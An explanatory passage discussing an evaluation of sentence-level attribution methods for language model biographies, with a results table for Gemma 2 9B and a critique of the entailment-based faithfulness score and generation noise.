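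*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers gave models lists of facts about a person and had them write a short biography. They then measured how well a chosen sentence from the biography was preserved when the prompt contained only the selected facts, and when those facts were removed. The faithfulness gap is the first score minus the second, so higher is better. The table gives the gap for Gemma 2 9B. ESCI is the researchers' own method, a small network trained on the model's prompts and responses.

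| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own explanation | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Gemini's explanation | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
| ESCI | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| Random | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

Gemma's own explanation ranks first on entailment but beats only the random control on the other two measures. String matching, which selects the facts whose words and numbers appear in the sentence, ranks fifth on entailment and first on log-likelihood.

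Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard, partly because log-likelihood favours methods that compute their scores from log-likelihood. But the low rank of string matching is a reason to doubt their entailment score. They told the models to use only the listed facts, so matching words should usually find the right facts. They also use string matching as an approximate reference answer.

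One possible cause is that their score ignores the "neutral" category, which covers texts that neither support nor contradict the sentence. Suppose the new biography leaves out the person's birthplace, and the entailment model gives probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.97 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction. The score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.01), or 0.67, even though the birthplace is missing.

The random control has a negative gap because it selects only a few of about 15 facts, and keeping a few facts preserves less of the biography than removing a few. A negative gap therefore does not by itself mean that a method is worse than chance. The gap also depends on how many facts each method selects, which the comparison does not hold constant.

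Generating new text adds noise, because a model can word its response differently even when the prompt stays the same. Rezaee and colleagues averaged over three runs. An evaluator can also generate several responses from the unaltered prompt and measure how much they differ. If removing a passage changes the response by no more than that amount, the change is not evidence that the passage mattered.
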